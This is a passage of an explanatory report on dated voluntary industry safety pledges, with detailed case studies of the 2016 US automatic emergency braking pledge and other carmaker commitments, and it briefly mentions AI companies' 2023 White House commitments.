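# Voluntary industry safety pledges with deadlines: which were kept, and what AI developers can learn from them

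## What is a dated voluntary safety pledge, and how can anyone tell whether it was kept?

A dated voluntary pledge is a public promise by companies to reach a stated result by a stated date, without a law requiring it. Carmakers have promised to fit automatic brakes, chemical firms to cut toxic releases, and food companies to use less salt and sugar. Governments like these pledges because regulations are slow and expensive to write and enforce. Companies like them because they keep control over the method and often the target, though their control over the target worries critics. The European Environment Agency's *Environmental Agreements* (1997) reports a complaint from Danish environmental groups that such agreements drift towards the lowest possible targets.

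Voluntary pledges became common in environmental policy. *Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Protection in the European Union* (Börkey and Lévêque, 1998) reports that industries and governments in the EU made 6 new agreements in 1981 and more than 45 in 1995. Most methods for judging a pledge also come from pollution research. AI developers made a set of commitments to the White House in 2023. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) concludes that future commitments need clear definitions and public verification, meaning checks on data or tests that the pledging firm does not control.

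### Three forms of pledge

Pledges differ most in how much say the government has. Börkey and Lévêque distinguish three forms on that basis, and Coglianese and Nash (2016) use nearly the same division in *Motivating Without Mandates*.

In a unilateral commitment, firms set their own target and rules, alone or through their trade association, and then announce them. *The Effectiveness of Partnerships With Commercial Actors to Improve Food Environments* describes one example, the Healthy Weight Commitment, in which sixteen large American food manufacturers pledged that together they would sell one trillion fewer calories in the United States by 2012 than in 2007, and 1.5 trillion fewer by 2015. These targets are unusually exact. Börkey and Lévêque found that the typical industry initiative has only qualitative aims and no provision for monitoring, reporting or sanctions.

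A negotiated agreement comes out of bargaining between industry and government, and each side usually gives something up. In 1996 German industry offered to cut its energy use per unit of output by 20% from 1990 levels by 2005, and the federal government announced it would hold back two planned rules, on waste heat and energy audits. The German constitution does not let the government sign such deals, so they have no legal force. The Dutch government signs individual contracts with firms, which civil courts can enforce. These contracts still count as voluntary because firms choose whether to enter them.

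The remaining form is the public voluntary programme, in which a government agency sets the terms and firms decide whether to accept them. In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) invited firms to join its 33/50 Program, named after its goals of cutting releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. A firm joined by sending a letter that promised some reduction, and the EPA sent back a certificate. In the magazine Resources in 1994, the economists Seema Arora and Timothy Cason pointed out that firms were free to break their promises.

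Forms of voluntary agreement are hard to separate in practice, and results from one may not apply to another. In *Challenges in Evaluating Voluntary Environmental Programs*, Harrison warns in particular against applying lessons from binding Dutch contracts to gentlemen's agreements.

### Why firms sign, and why some let others do the work

Coglianese and Nash's review of the research found that firms join voluntary programs to head off or soften regulation, to look good to customers, neighbours and investors, and in some cases because their managers care about the issue. Firms that join tend to be larger, with bigger toxic releases, heavier regulation and larger advertising budgets, which fits the first two motives fairly well. Regulatory threat, the belief among firms that a binding rule will follow if the voluntary effort fails, seems to be a strong motive, and economists have built formal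 models of it. Harrison cites a European Commission survey in which roughly two thirds of industry respondents named the chance to avoid or postpone regulation as the main benefit of an agreement. A firm with a poor record may also sign to get a smokescreen, as Brouhle, Griffiths and Wolverton (2007) mention in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of EPA Voluntary Programs*.

The same incentives lead to free riding, in which a firm benefits from other firms' efforts without contributing. If an industry's joint effort keeps a new law away, every firm escapes the law, including any that did nothing and saved the expense. Each firm can reason this way, so the effort may collapse even though all of them would prefer the pledge to the law. The risk is greatest when the industry is responsible for the target as a whole and nobody can punish an individual firm for falling behind. Dutch authorities avoid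 this by writing each firm's share of the target into its operating permit. When Börkey and Lévêque wrote, it was less clear how often free riding actually made pledges fail. They knew of a German pledge to phase out ozone-depleting gases that had beaten its targets without penalties for individual firms, though cheap substitutes and consumer pressure had made those targets easy to meet.

### What makes a pledge checkable

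An outsider who wants to check a pledge needs to know whom it covers, which quantity it concerns, the baseline (the year or level from which progress counts), the target level, the deadline, who checks, and what happens if the firms fail. The European Commission's *Environmental Agreements at Community Level* (2002) lists much the same items as conditions for recognising an industry agreement. The Commission wanted agreements to cover the vast majority of the sector, with a well-defined baseline, interim targets for long agreements, independent verifiers and published results. It kept the option of proposing a binding law if an agreement failed.

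Two real pledges, the German one and a programme that the EPA launched for American metal finishers in 1998, look like this:

| Question | German industry's energy pledge | US metal finishers' Strategic Goals Program |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does it cover? | 19 branch associations, with over 70% of industrial energy use | Plants that chose to join, 550 of them by 2002 |
| Which quantity? | Energy use per unit of output | Seven, including water use, energy use and releases of organic chemicals |
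| From which baseline? | 1990 | 1992, or another year if a plant lacked figures |
| To what level? | 20% lower | 50% less water, 25% less energy, 90% lower organic releases, and so on |
| By when? | 2005 | 2002 |
| Who checks? | An independent economic research institute | A technical centre that surveyed the plants every year |
| What if it fails? | The government could revive the two rules it had held back | A strict wastewater rule, proposed in 1995, hung over the industry |

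A pledge's coverage matters. This is the share of an industry, by output or by harm caused, that has signed. The German signatories used over 70% of industrial energy, while an energy tax would have covered all of it.

The same outcome can count as a rise or a fall, depending on which quantity is measured. In 1996 the French aluminium company Péchiney agreed to cut its CO2 emissions from energy by 19% per unit of output by 2000. It also expected to make 30% more aluminium, so Börkey and Lévêque estimated that its total CO2 emissions would rise slightly.

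The baseline is the easiest part of a pledge to manipulate. A metal finisher that joined its industry's programme in 2000 could count eight years of earlier savings towards its targets. Canada's programme for toxic substances let each plant choose any base year after 1987, including one when its releases happened to be high.

Some pledges set no specific level of performance. Under a Canadian chemical industry code that Harrison quotes, firms undertake to know about their emissions and to control them "when necessary", but the code doesn't specify which emissions or how much control. Harrison compares an industry that evaluates itself to students who write and grade their own exams.

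### Three tests

A pledge can be judged by three separate tests: whether the firms did what they promised, whether they did more than they would have without the pledge (the counterfactual), and whether harm fell. A pledge can pass one and fail another. If firms promise a 60% cut and manage 50%, while similar firms that made no pledge manage 10%, they have broken their promise but still cut far more than their peers.

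Checking whether a pledge was kept means comparing the result with the pledge's text, but often there is no result to compare. Lu and two co-authors (2025) followed 1,041 firms whose targets for cutting carbon emissions ended in 2020. They found that 88 had failed and that another 320 targets had "disappeared". According to *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (Columbia News Service, 2025), this means the firm had stopped reporting progress or had moved the goal to a later date. A pledge can therefore be kept, missed, or impossible for outsiders to judge.

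The counterfactual is harder because nobody observes it. The European Environment Agency describes the problem using three quantities. R is the level of pollution when the pledge starts, C is the level when someone evaluates the pledge, and B is the level that would have been reached by then under business as usual. The agency calls R − C the improvement and B − C the effectiveness. Improvement is easy to compute, but it includes the effects of everything else that happened after the pledge started, such as changes in oil prices or the closing of an old plant.

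Evaluators estimate B mainly by projecting the earlier trend forward or by looking at comparable firms that did not sign. Morgenstern, Pizer and Shih (2007), in *Evaluating Voluntary Climate Programs in the US*, explain the weakness of each. Forecasts depend on too many unpredictable things, and the firms that sign may differ systematically from the rest, for instance by being bigger, faster growing or better managed. Randomly assigning firms to a programme would solve this, but governments almost never do it.

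Even a rough trend can show whether a pledge required new effort. Börkey and Lévêque report that German industry improved its energy efficiency by 1.8% a year between 1970 and 1993, and that its climate pledge implied only 1.2% a year. Brouhle and colleagues give different figures, 2.3% and 1.3%, but on either set German industry could keep its promise without doing anything new if the old trend continued.

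The European Environment Agency would ideally also have compared each of the six agreements it studied with a tax or law used instead, but it had no data to do this for any of them.

The harm test exists because firms tend to promise things that are easy to count, such as tonnes released or devices fitted, when the public cares about illness and injury. A fall in tonnes may not mean less harm. In Canada's register of toxic releases, to which firms must report by law, on-site releases fell by 30% in weight between 1993 and 1998. But when Harrison and Werner Antweiler weighted each substance by its toxicity, the fall became a 9% rise, because the mix had shifted towards more dangerous substances. Their measure is closer to harm than tonnes are, but it does not account for how much of each substance people breathed or drank.

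### A worked example

Suppose a group of chemical makers released 1,000 tonnes of a solvent in the baseline year. Some years later, when their releases have already fallen to 800 tonnes, they sign a pledge to reach half the baseline level. At the deadline, they release 500 tonnes. A similar group of firms that did not sign also released 800 tonnes when the pledge began, and releases 600 at the deadline.

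The industry reports a cut of 500 tonnes, or 50%. This is true, and the firms have kept their promise. But 200 of those tonnes had gone before anyone signed, so the cut since the pledge began is R − C = 800 − 500 = 300 tonnes. The non-signers managed 200 tonnes over the same years with no pledge, which puts B at 600. What one can credit to the pledge is then B − C = 600 − 500, about 100 tonnes, a fifth of the headline figure. (Had the firms promised to halve releases from the level at signing, their target would have been 400 tonnes, and the same performance would have been a failure.)

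The 100 tonnes is only an estimate of the pledge's effect. It is too high if the signers were the firms that already had cleaner equipment on order, because some of that reduction would have happened anyway. Harrison thinks this kind of self-selection usually makes voluntary programmes look better than they are. The estimate can also be too low if non-signers cut releases because the signers' demand brought a cleaner solvent onto the market, since the pledge then deserves some credit for their 200 tonnes too. Arora and Cason believed they saw such spillovers in the 33/50 Program.

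Projecting the earlier trend gives another estimate. Suppose the baseline year is as far before the signing as the deadline is after it. A straight line from 1,000 through 800 reaches 600 at the deadline, which matches the estimate from the non-signers. A constant percentage decline, 20% in each period, reaches 640 and raises the credit by 40%, to 140 tonnes. Both are reasonable ways to extend a trend.

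These calculations don't measure harm. If the remaining 500 tonnes are a substitute more than twice as toxic per tonne as the old solvent, the danger has increased even though the tonnage has halved.

### Which pledges anyone can study

Nobody has compiled a census of dated voluntary pledges. Börkey and Lévêque drew on a United Nations inventory of 88 industry commitments worldwide and a European Commission survey of 312 agreements in the EU. The survey lists 11 for Italy, where other researchers had found at least 24. Counts also differ for a single agency. Morgenstern and colleagues cite a 2005 survey that found 87 voluntary programmes at the EPA, while Brouhle and colleagues, also relying on work from 2005, give a figure of "over 50". These lists also mix dated targets with codes of conduct that have no numerical target or deadline.

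Researchers can only evaluate a pledge when somebody kept figures, and many agreements never required any. The pledges on cars, chemicals, food, aviation and cocoa that they have examined closely are therefore the best-documented ones, not a random sample, and they probably make pledges as a whole look better than they are. Harrison notes that her own three case studies are programmes that people often cite as particular successes.

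## Did carmakers fit automatic emergency braking by the date they promised?

In March 2016 twenty carmakers promised to put automatic emergency braking on nearly every new car and light truck they sold in the United States. All twenty had done so by the end of August 2023, which was on time under the letters they signed and a year late under the simplest reading of the public announcement. This pledge is easier to check than most dated pledges because each company had its own target and published its own percentage. It is much harder to tell how much the pledge changed, and whether it prevented a stronger rule.

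### What the carmakers promised

An automatic emergency braking system monitors the road ahead with radar, cameras or lasers. It can warn the driver of a coming collision, brake if the driver does nothing, and add force if the driver brakes too gently. The carmakers promised the warning and the automatic braking, but not the added force.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by insurers, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, brokered the pledge. They began with ten carmakers (U.S. Department of Transportation, *U.S. DOT and IIHS Announce Historic Commitment from 10 Automakers*, 2015). After a winter of meetings there were twenty, with more than 99% of the American market (IIHS, 2016), so almost no carmaker outside the pledge could undercut the signers by leaving out automatic braking.

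NHTSA's *Docket Submission of Commitments to Advancing Automatic Emergency Braking Technology* (2016) collects the companies' individual letters. The companies promised to make the system standard on "substantially all" light vehicles, which they defined as 95% of those built for the US market in a production year. For vehicles of up to 8,500 pounds (a weight rating that includes the load), that year ran from 1 September 2022 to 31 August 2023. For heavier pickups and vans of up to 10,000 pounds, it began on 1 September 2025. Carmakers could exclude police and emergency vehicles and models due for redesign or retirement within 12 months. Cars with manual gearboxes got two more years.

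A carmaker therefore kept its promise if 95% of its cars, not counting exempt ones, had automatic emergency braking. More than one in twenty of all its cars could still lack it.

The required performance was modest. In the IIHS track test, a car drives towards a stationary vehicle five times at 12 mph and five times at about 25 mph (24 in the letters). A system passed if it cut the car's speed by an average of more than 10 mph at either speed, or more than 5 mph at both. A car approaching at 24 mph could pass even if it hit the vehicle ahead at 13 mph, or at 18 mph if it also slowed from 12 mph to under 7. The warning had to sound at least 2.4 seconds before impact when the vehicle ahead was braking and 2.0 seconds when it was moving more slowly than the car. The companies dropped NHTSA's third warning test, in which the vehicle ahead has stopped.

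### How the carmakers reported, and what they reported

Each company agreed to file a report in a public docket by 31 October every year from 2017, giving the share of its vehicles that met the terms, until it reached the target. NHTSA and IIHS published the results, and Consumer Reports helped to monitor them. The table combines yearly figures from NHTSA for 2017 to 2019, from IIHS's *10 automakers fulfill automatic emergency braking pledge ahead of schedule* (2020) and *Three more automakers fulfill pledge to make autobrake nearly universal* (2022), and from *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles* (2023). Each column is a production year ending 31 August, and the numbers are percentages of vehicles up to 8,500 pounds.

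| Carmaker | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Mercedes-Benz | 96 | 96 | 99 | 97 | 97 | 97 | 100 |
| Volvo | 68 | 93 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Audi | 73 | 87 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 95+ | 95+ |
| Toyota | 56 | 90 | 92 | 97 | 97 | 95+ | 95+ |
| Volkswagen | 36 | 69 | 92 | 98 | 98 | 95+ | 95+ |
| BMW | 28 | 49 | 84 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
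| Subaru | 47 | 57 | 84 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Mazda | 24 | 61 | 80 | 96 | 96 | 95+ | 95+ |
| Hyundai | 9 | 18 | 78 | 96 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Honda | 30 | 61 | 86 | 94 | 96 | 93 | 100 |
| Ford | 1 | 6 | 65 | 91 | 96 | 98 | 98 |
| Nissan | 14 | 78 | 86 | 93 | 93 | 100 | 100 |
| Mitsubishi | 3 | 6 | 5 | 39 | 92 | 99 | 100 |
| Stellantis (Fiat Chrysler until 2021) | 6 | 10 | 10 | 14 | 43 | 96 | 96 |
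| Kia | 11 | 13 | 59 | 75 | 89 | 94 | 100 |
| General Motors | 20 | 24 | 29 | 47 | 58 | 73 | 98 |
| Jaguar Land Rover | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 75 | 99 |
| Maserati | 30 | 27 | 69 | 48 | 72 | 71 | 96 |
| Porsche | 0 | 8 | 38 | 55 | 59 | 70 | 96 |

In the first reporting year, about 30% of the twenty companies' new vehicles had automatic emergency braking. Progress varied widely between companies, partly because the pledge had no interim milestones. Ford went from 6% to 65% in a year. Fiat Chrysler was at 14% four years after signing, and Consumer Reports singled it out in the 2020 release. As Stellantis, the company then went from 43% to 96% between 2021 and 2022. General Motors still had a quarter of its vehicles to equip in the final year.

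The companies reported these figures themselves and attested that their systems met the performance terms. The pledge did not provide for outside testing of a sample of cars. The companies' letters also differ on what to report. Audi promised to report the share of vehicles that "conform to the specifications of this document", while BMW promised to report the share "with an AEB system". IIHS did run its own track tests of individual models for its safety ratings, and by 2022 it found that most manufacturers' standard systems earned its top grade, which is above the level the pledge required.

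Consumer Reports also counted the share of each company's models on which the system was standard on every version. Comparing the two counts shows that a reported percentage can depend heavily on paperwork. For 2020, Jaguar Land Rover reported that 0% of its vehicles conformed, yet Consumer Reports found automatic braking standard on all of its 2021 models. The company had not certified that its systems met the pledge's terms, so part of its later jump from 0 to 60% probably came from certification rather than changes to the cars.

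Reporting also ended early for the companies that did well. BMW and Tesla filed nothing for 2022, so IIHS carried over their old figures, and four companies appear only as "95+". These gaps matter a little because a company can fall back below 95% after reaching it. Honda reached it in 2021 and slipped to 93% the next year because of supply problems, but IIHS still counted it as having fulfilled the pledge.

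### Did they meet the date?

IIHS's 2016 fact sheet gave the date as "no later than Sept. 1, 2022". Read literally, that means nearly all new vehicles should have had automatic emergency braking by that day. In the production year that ended the day before, 14 companies had fitted it to at least 95% of their vehicles. IIHS counted 15 by including Honda. Kia missed 95% by one percentage point, and General Motors, Jaguar Land Rover, Maserati and Porsche were between 70% and 75%. On this reading, a quarter of the signers broke their promise.

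The letters, which the companies signed in 2016, set a different test: whether 95% of the vehicles built in the twelve months from 1 September 2022 had the system. All twenty companies passed. The opening of the same announcement also refers to a reporting year that begins on that date, so it is fair to say the companies kept the pledge. But the announcement and the letters gave deadlines that differed by up to a year, and anyone who knew only the fact sheet would have expected every new car in showrooms to have the system in autumn 2022.

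Maserati's case shows why yearly averages are hard to interpret near a deadline. When IIHS published the company's 71% figure in December 2022, Maserati replied that the figure described the previous model year and that the system was already standard across its 2023 range, according to Claims Journal. Its next figure was 96%.

### The heavier trucks

Pickups and vans between 8,501 and 10,000 pounds, such as the Ford F-250, had a deadline three years later. Only five of the signers build them for the American market. IIHS announced in *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2 December 2026) that Stellantis had put automatic emergency braking on 100% of its heavier vehicles in the production year that ended in August. The other four had already met the target, so IIHS declared the whole pledge fulfilled.

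This result is weaker than it sounds because, as IIHS explains, heavier trucks had no target of their own. A company qualified once 95% of all its vehicles up to 10,000 pounds had the system. Light cars sell in far larger numbers, so a company could qualify while most of its big trucks went without it. General Motors did so in 2023 with the system on 6% of its heavier vehicles. Ford had it on 78% of its heavier vehicles, and Stellantis, which had not yet qualified, on 47%. Yet in 2016 IIHS and NHTSA had told the public that the system would be standard on "virtually all" trucks in this weight range.

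By 2026 Mercedes-Benz, Nissan and Stellantis had fitted automatic emergency braking to all of their heavier vehicles. IIHS's announcement gives no current share for Ford or General Motors, so it does not show whether carmakers kept the pledge, as the public understood it, for big pickups. These vehicles matter out of proportion to their numbers because their weight makes them especially dangerous to other road users, as IIHS president David Harkey pointed out.

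### How many crashes did it prevent?

In the largest study of automatic emergency braking, vehicles with the system had 49% fewer crashes in which they struck the vehicle ahead. The reduction was 46% for models from 2015 to 2017 and 52% for models from 2021 to 2023, so the systems improved during the pledge period. The study comes from a partnership of carmakers and NHTSA that pools data through MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* linked equipment records from nine carmakers to police reports on 21.2 million crashes in 16 states (MITRE, 2025). The records covered 98 million vehicles (Automotive Dive, *AEB tech has led to fewer rear-end crashes*).

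IIHS found a similar result for pickups. In police reports from 25 states for 2017 to 2020, pickups with automatic braking hit the vehicle ahead 43% less often per year of registration than pickups without it, according to F&I Magazine's *Automatic Brakes Cut Crashes, Studies Say*.

Neither study was randomized, and people who bought early systems as an option may have been more careful drivers to begin with. Carmakers also helped direct the MITRE study, though MITRE ran it as an independent party. Still, the two groups used different data and reached similar results, and bias alone seems unlikely to explain a halving of rear-end crashes.

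In 2016 IIHS forecast that the pledge would prevent 28,000 crashes and 12,000 injuries by 2025. It later raised this to 42,000 crashes and 20,000 injuries, after its research suggested that automatic emergency braking cut rear-end crashes by half instead of the 40% it had first assumed, and it repeated the higher forecast in its 2023 announcement. The forecast relies on NHTSA's estimate that a rule could not have taken effect before 2025. Even if the forecast is right, 42,000 crashes is a small number beside the roughly 2.2 million rear-end crashes that police recorded in 2019 alone, because it covers only vehicles that would otherwise have lacked the system, and new vehicles take many years to replace old ones.

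The pledge's effect on deaths is smaller than its effect on crashes. Rear-end crashes made up 32.5% of all American crashes in 2019 but only 7.1% of fatal ones, according to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*. The pledge did not cover pedestrian deaths, which rose from 4,302 in 2010 to 6,272 in 2019. Many carmakers added pedestrian detection anyway, and the MITRE study credits it with a 9% fall in single-vehicle frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside cars.

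### Would carmakers have done it anyway?

Almost every carmaker in the market had signed, which left hardly any non-signers to compare them with.

Some companies needed no pledge. Tesla and Mercedes-Benz were above 95% in the first reporting year, and by spring 2016 Toyota had announced that 25 of its 30 models would have automatic braking by 2017. Safety ratings and awards also encouraged carmakers to fit it. NHTSA began to list automatic braking as a recommended technology in its star-rating programme from the 2018 model year, IIHS made it count towards its safety awards, and Consumer Reports gave models extra points for it.

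Two earlier technologies, electronic stability control and rear-view systems, reached only about 70% of vehicles while they were recommended features in NHTSA's rating programme. Automatic braking reached about 90% of new light vehicles in 2022. If ratings alone would also have brought it to about 70%, the pledge added around 20 percentage points that year. This comparison is crude because the technologies differ in cost and appeal.

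The carmakers that lagged are the better evidence of the deadline's effect. Stellantis, General Motors, Porsche and Jaguar Land Rover were slow to fit the technology, but all four passed 95% in the last two years before the pledge fell due. The deadline is the obvious explanation. Congress's order in November 2021 that NHTSA write a binding rule may also have pushed them, but carmakers generally choose a model's equipment well before they build it, and the rule was still years from taking effect.

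### Did the pledge displace a stronger rule?

On 13 January 2016, two months before the announcement, three consumer and safety groups petitioned NHTSA for a binding rule on all three braking functions. When the pledge appeared, the Center for Auto Safety's *CAS Calls NHTSA-Auto Industry Secret Automatic Emergency Braking (AEB) Deal a Safety* (2016) described it as "inadequate, unenforceable and expensive". The group considered it expensive because companies could keep selling the brakes in costly option packages until 2022.

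In a letter that Consumer Watchdog (2016) published in May, the petitioners objected that a system could pass by slowing a car from 12 mph to 2 mph, although Honda already sold cars that could stop from 40 mph. They said a carmaker whose brakes failed to perform would face no compliance test or recall, and could abandon the promise without telling anyone. They also predicted that such low targets would "freeze" the technology for a decade. Consumer advocates sued because NHTSA did not reply to the petition within the 120 days the law allows (Public Citizen, *Consumer Advocates Sue NHTSA for Ignoring Automatic Emergency Braking Petition*).

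NHTSA refused the petition in January 2017 (Federal Register, 2017). It argued that ratings and the pledge together would bring benefits "substantially similar" to those of the requested rule, that there was no market failure to correct, and that its staff's time was better spent on other rules. It also said the pledge would make the brakes standard up to three years sooner than a rule would, because rules on complex technology often take six to ten years from research to full use. If the pledge fell short, NHTSA could still write a rule later.

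The petitioners and NHTSA were partly measuring different things. The petitioners compared the pledge's six-year wait with the "three to four years" that Transportation Secretary Anthony Foxx had given for writing a rule. That figure leaves out the time carmakers then get to comply, which NHTSA's estimate included.

The history of the eventual rule allows a rough check on the claim that the pledge gained two or three years. Congress ordered the rule in November 2021, and NHTSA set compliance for September 2029, nearly eight years later. If a rule had taken as long after the January 2016 petition, compliance would have come in late 2023, a few months after the last carmakers fulfilled the pledge. If compliance slips to 2031, as NHTSA now proposes, the comparable date is late 2025, and the claim looks about right. But a 2016 rule with milder tests might have moved faster than the demanding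 one NHTSA wrote, so "years sooner" is plausible but not established.

The petitioners were wrong about the freeze, since carmakers went well past the minimum. IIHS dropped its original braking test from its award criteria because nearly everyone did well on it. But the petitioners were right that the pledged level was too low to address most of the harm. In 2024 NHTSA itself wrote that the vast majority of deaths and injuries occur above 25 mph, beyond the speeds the pledge covered.

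The carmakers' letters expressly left NHTSA free to pursue other measures. NHTSA chose to treat the pledge as a reason to delay a rule, and it took an act of Congress to reverse that decision.

### The 2024 standard and where it stands

In spring 2024 NHTSA issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, which applies to all light vehicles up to 10,000 pounds, with no 5% allowance. The difference in ambition is large:

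| | 2016 pledge | 2024 standard |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead | Slow by 10 mph from 12 or 24 mph, or by 5 mph from both | Avoid contact at up to 62 mph |
| Pedestrians | Nothing | Detect and avoid them, in daylight and in the dark |
| Operating range | Not specified | Brake for vehicles at up to 90 mph and for pedestrians at up to 45 mph |
| False alarms | Nothing | Tests for needless braking |
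| If a vehicle fails | No consequence | Recall |

NHTSA estimates that each year the standard will save at least 362 lives, prevent 24,321 injuries and cost about $354 million. Most vehicles need only better software, and about 5% need an extra radar sensor.

The carmakers' trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, asked NHTSA to reconsider the rule. NHTSA made minor changes in November 2024 but kept the 2029 date, according to Harris, Cheatum and Brown's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (2026). The Alliance then sued in the federal appeals court in Washington on 17 January 2025. Its press release, *Automakers Seek Repeal of Biden Department of Transportation's Flawed Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025), cited the carmakers' voluntary commitment as background. Consumer Reports, which had helped to monitor that commitment, called the lawsuit "profoundly disappointing" in *Auto industry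 group sues to stop lifesaving automatic emergency braking rule*. Three days after the filing, the new Trump administration ordered a review of pending rules, and in February the court put the case on hold at the government's request.

On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed to move the compliance date for its automatic emergency braking rule from September 2029 to September 2031, and to 2032 for small manufacturers. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, argued in *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". In preliminary tests, 2025 models still struggled to avoid contact consistently at high speed and in poor light. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary because carmakers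 already had more than five years to comply and about 90% of new cars have some form of automatic emergency braking.

The extension is still a proposal, open to public comment for 60 days after its formal publication, and the 2029 date remains in force until NHTSA finalises the extension. NHTSA is also asking for evidence on whether the tests are practicable and on the risks of unexpected braking, so the requirements could change as well as the date.

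## What became of other carmaker pledges?

Carmakers have made dated promises besides the one on automatic braking. In the United States, they promised to make pickups and SUVs less deadly to smaller cars, and they met the deadline. They later promised to remind drivers to check the back seat for children, and their trade group reported good progress just before that deadline. In Europe, they promised to lower the average CO2 emissions of new cars but missed the target. They also joined a plan for cars that call the emergency services after a crash, but it fell years behind schedule until EU law required the system.

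### Pickups and SUVs that ride over cars

Structures in the front of a car crumple to absorb the energy of a crash. Pickups and SUVs used to carry theirs higher, so they could miss a car's crumple zone and ride up over its bonnet. By 2001 light trucks (pickups, SUVs and vans) made up half of American light-vehicle sales. In *Initiatives to Address Vehicle Compatibility* (2003), NHTSA made the mismatch one of its highest priorities. It planned about a year of crash tests before deciding whether to start writing a rule.

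Six months later, on 4 December 2003, fifteen carmakers accounting for virtually all American sales announced their own pledge, which The Auto Channel's *Automakers Enhance Occupant Safety With New Voluntary Commitment* (2003) reproduces. They promised that by September 2009 all their vehicles would meet new criteria for head-on crashes and for crashes in which one vehicle hits another's side. Unlike the braking pledge, this one had an interim milestone, which required half of all vehicles to meet the side-impact criteria by September 2007.

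*Evaluation of the Enhancing Vehicle-to-Vehicle Crash Compatibility Agreement* (Greenwell, 2012), a study for NHTSA, describes the design rule for light trucks. A truck complied if its main energy-absorbing structure covered at least half of the zone where a car's bumper sits, 16 to 20 inches above the ground, and at least half of the structure lay inside that zone. A truck that sat too high could instead have a second structure underneath, with its lower edge no higher than 16 inches. Carmakers could exempt any truck that they judged would lose too much usefulness by complying.

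This rule covered only position, so a flimsy bar at the right height would have passed. In May 2006 the carmakers added a strength test, in which the second structure had to withstand 100 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of ten tonnes, before the device pressing on it had moved 400 millimetres.

By their own certification, the carmakers met the deadline, with every light truck of model year 2010 complying. But Insurance-Canada.ca's *Effort To Make SUVs, Pickups Less Deadly To Car Occupants In Crashes*, which reprints an IIHS release, reports that 54% of 2004 models and 81% of 2007 models already complied. Carmakers had designed most 2004 models before they signed, so more than half of the work was probably done by then. The Ford F-150 had met the criteria since model year 2000.

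### Did fewer people die in the cars they hit?

*Automakers Achieve Enhanced Safety with Voluntary Commitment's September 1st Milestone* (The Auto Channel, 2009), the industry's announcement of success, relied on an IIHS study of trucks from model years 2000 to 2003. Belted car drivers were 19% less likely to die in a frontal crash with a truck that already met the criteria than with one that didn't, and the figure for side impacts was the same. This is evidence that the design works, but it can't show what the pledge did, because all of those trucks were older than the pledge.

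Greenwell came closer to testing the pledge by comparing each truck model's last three model years before certification with its first three afterwards. For both groups, he counted deaths in the cars they struck during the same calendar years and divided by the number of those trucks registered.

| Striking vehicle | Car deaths per million registration-years, before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
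| Pickups and SUVs together | 48.7 | 44.8 | 8% lower |
| SUVs | 37.8 | 31.2 | 17% lower |
| Pickups | 63.2 | 66.3 | 5% higher (could be chance) |

The overall fall was statistically significant, but only 34 of the 57 models improved, a split that could be due to chance. Greenwell found no explanation for the gap between SUVs and pickups and concluded that the evidence did not support an "unequivocal conclusion" that the pledge had worked. In 2003 the carmakers had forecast that better matching of front ends would cut deaths by 16% to 28%. In head-on crashes, where that forecast applies most directly, Greenwell found an 11% fall, which could also be due to chance.

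Crash tests suggest that results were uneven partly because a truck could comply with the pledge and be no safer for the people it hit. Patel, Prasad and Mohan, in *NHTSA's Recent Test Program on Vehicle Compatibility*, tested three trucks that relied on a second structure, and all three passed the pledged strength test. When a Ford F-250 hit a small Ford Focus, the dummies in the Focus fared better if the F-250 had its extra beam. The Honda Ridgeline and the Chevrolet Silverado both produced high injury readings in the Focus. In a computer simulation, the Silverado's extra structure made almost no difference to how the smaller car crumpled, and the car did slightly better without it.

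Over a longer period, the record for SUVs is good. *Trends in aggressivity and driver risk for cars, SUVs, and pickups* (2019), a peer-reviewed study funded by IIHS, found that SUVs were 132% more likely than cars to kill the driver of a car they hit in 1989–1992, but only 28% more likely in 2013–2016. Most of the fall came after 2009. For pickups, the figure was 158% at the start and 159% at the end. Monfort, in *Crash incompatibility between cars, SUVs, and pickups in 2017-2022*, found that pickups had since improved too, from 2.5 times the rate of cars in 2011–2016 to 1.9 times.

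IIHS credits the pledge for much of this, but it helped broker the pledge and so is partly judging its own work. Cars also gained side airbags and stronger bodies in these years, and nobody has cleanly separated the effects.

Weight, which the pledge did not limit, explains much of the remaining danger that pickups pose to other drivers. Pickups of 3,500 to 4,000 pounds were only 23% more likely than cars of similar weight to kill the other driver. But pickups have become heavier. IIHS's *Supersizing vehicles offers minimal safety benefits* (2025) reports that 97% of late-model pickups weighed more than 4,000 pounds in 2017–2022, up from 91% in 2011–2016. Above that weight, another 500 pounds adds seven deaths per million registered vehicle-years in the cars that pickups hit, and prevents fewer than one pickup driver's death.

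### Reminders to check the back seat

By June 2019, more than 800 American children had died of heatstroke in cars since records began in 1998. That September, the two main carmakers' associations pledged to make rear seat reminders standard by model year 2025. Their members made 98% of the cars and light trucks sold in the country, according to *Carmakers agree to add rear seat reminders to prevent deaths*. Tesla belonged to neither association and didn't join the pledge. The industry argued that a pledge would be faster than a rule, as NHTSA had argued about automatic braking. CBS News' *Carmakers to add alerts to prevent child heatstroke deaths* puts the time needed to make a rule at four to eight years. The House of Representatives was considering a bill to require such alerts, the Associated Press (2019) reported.

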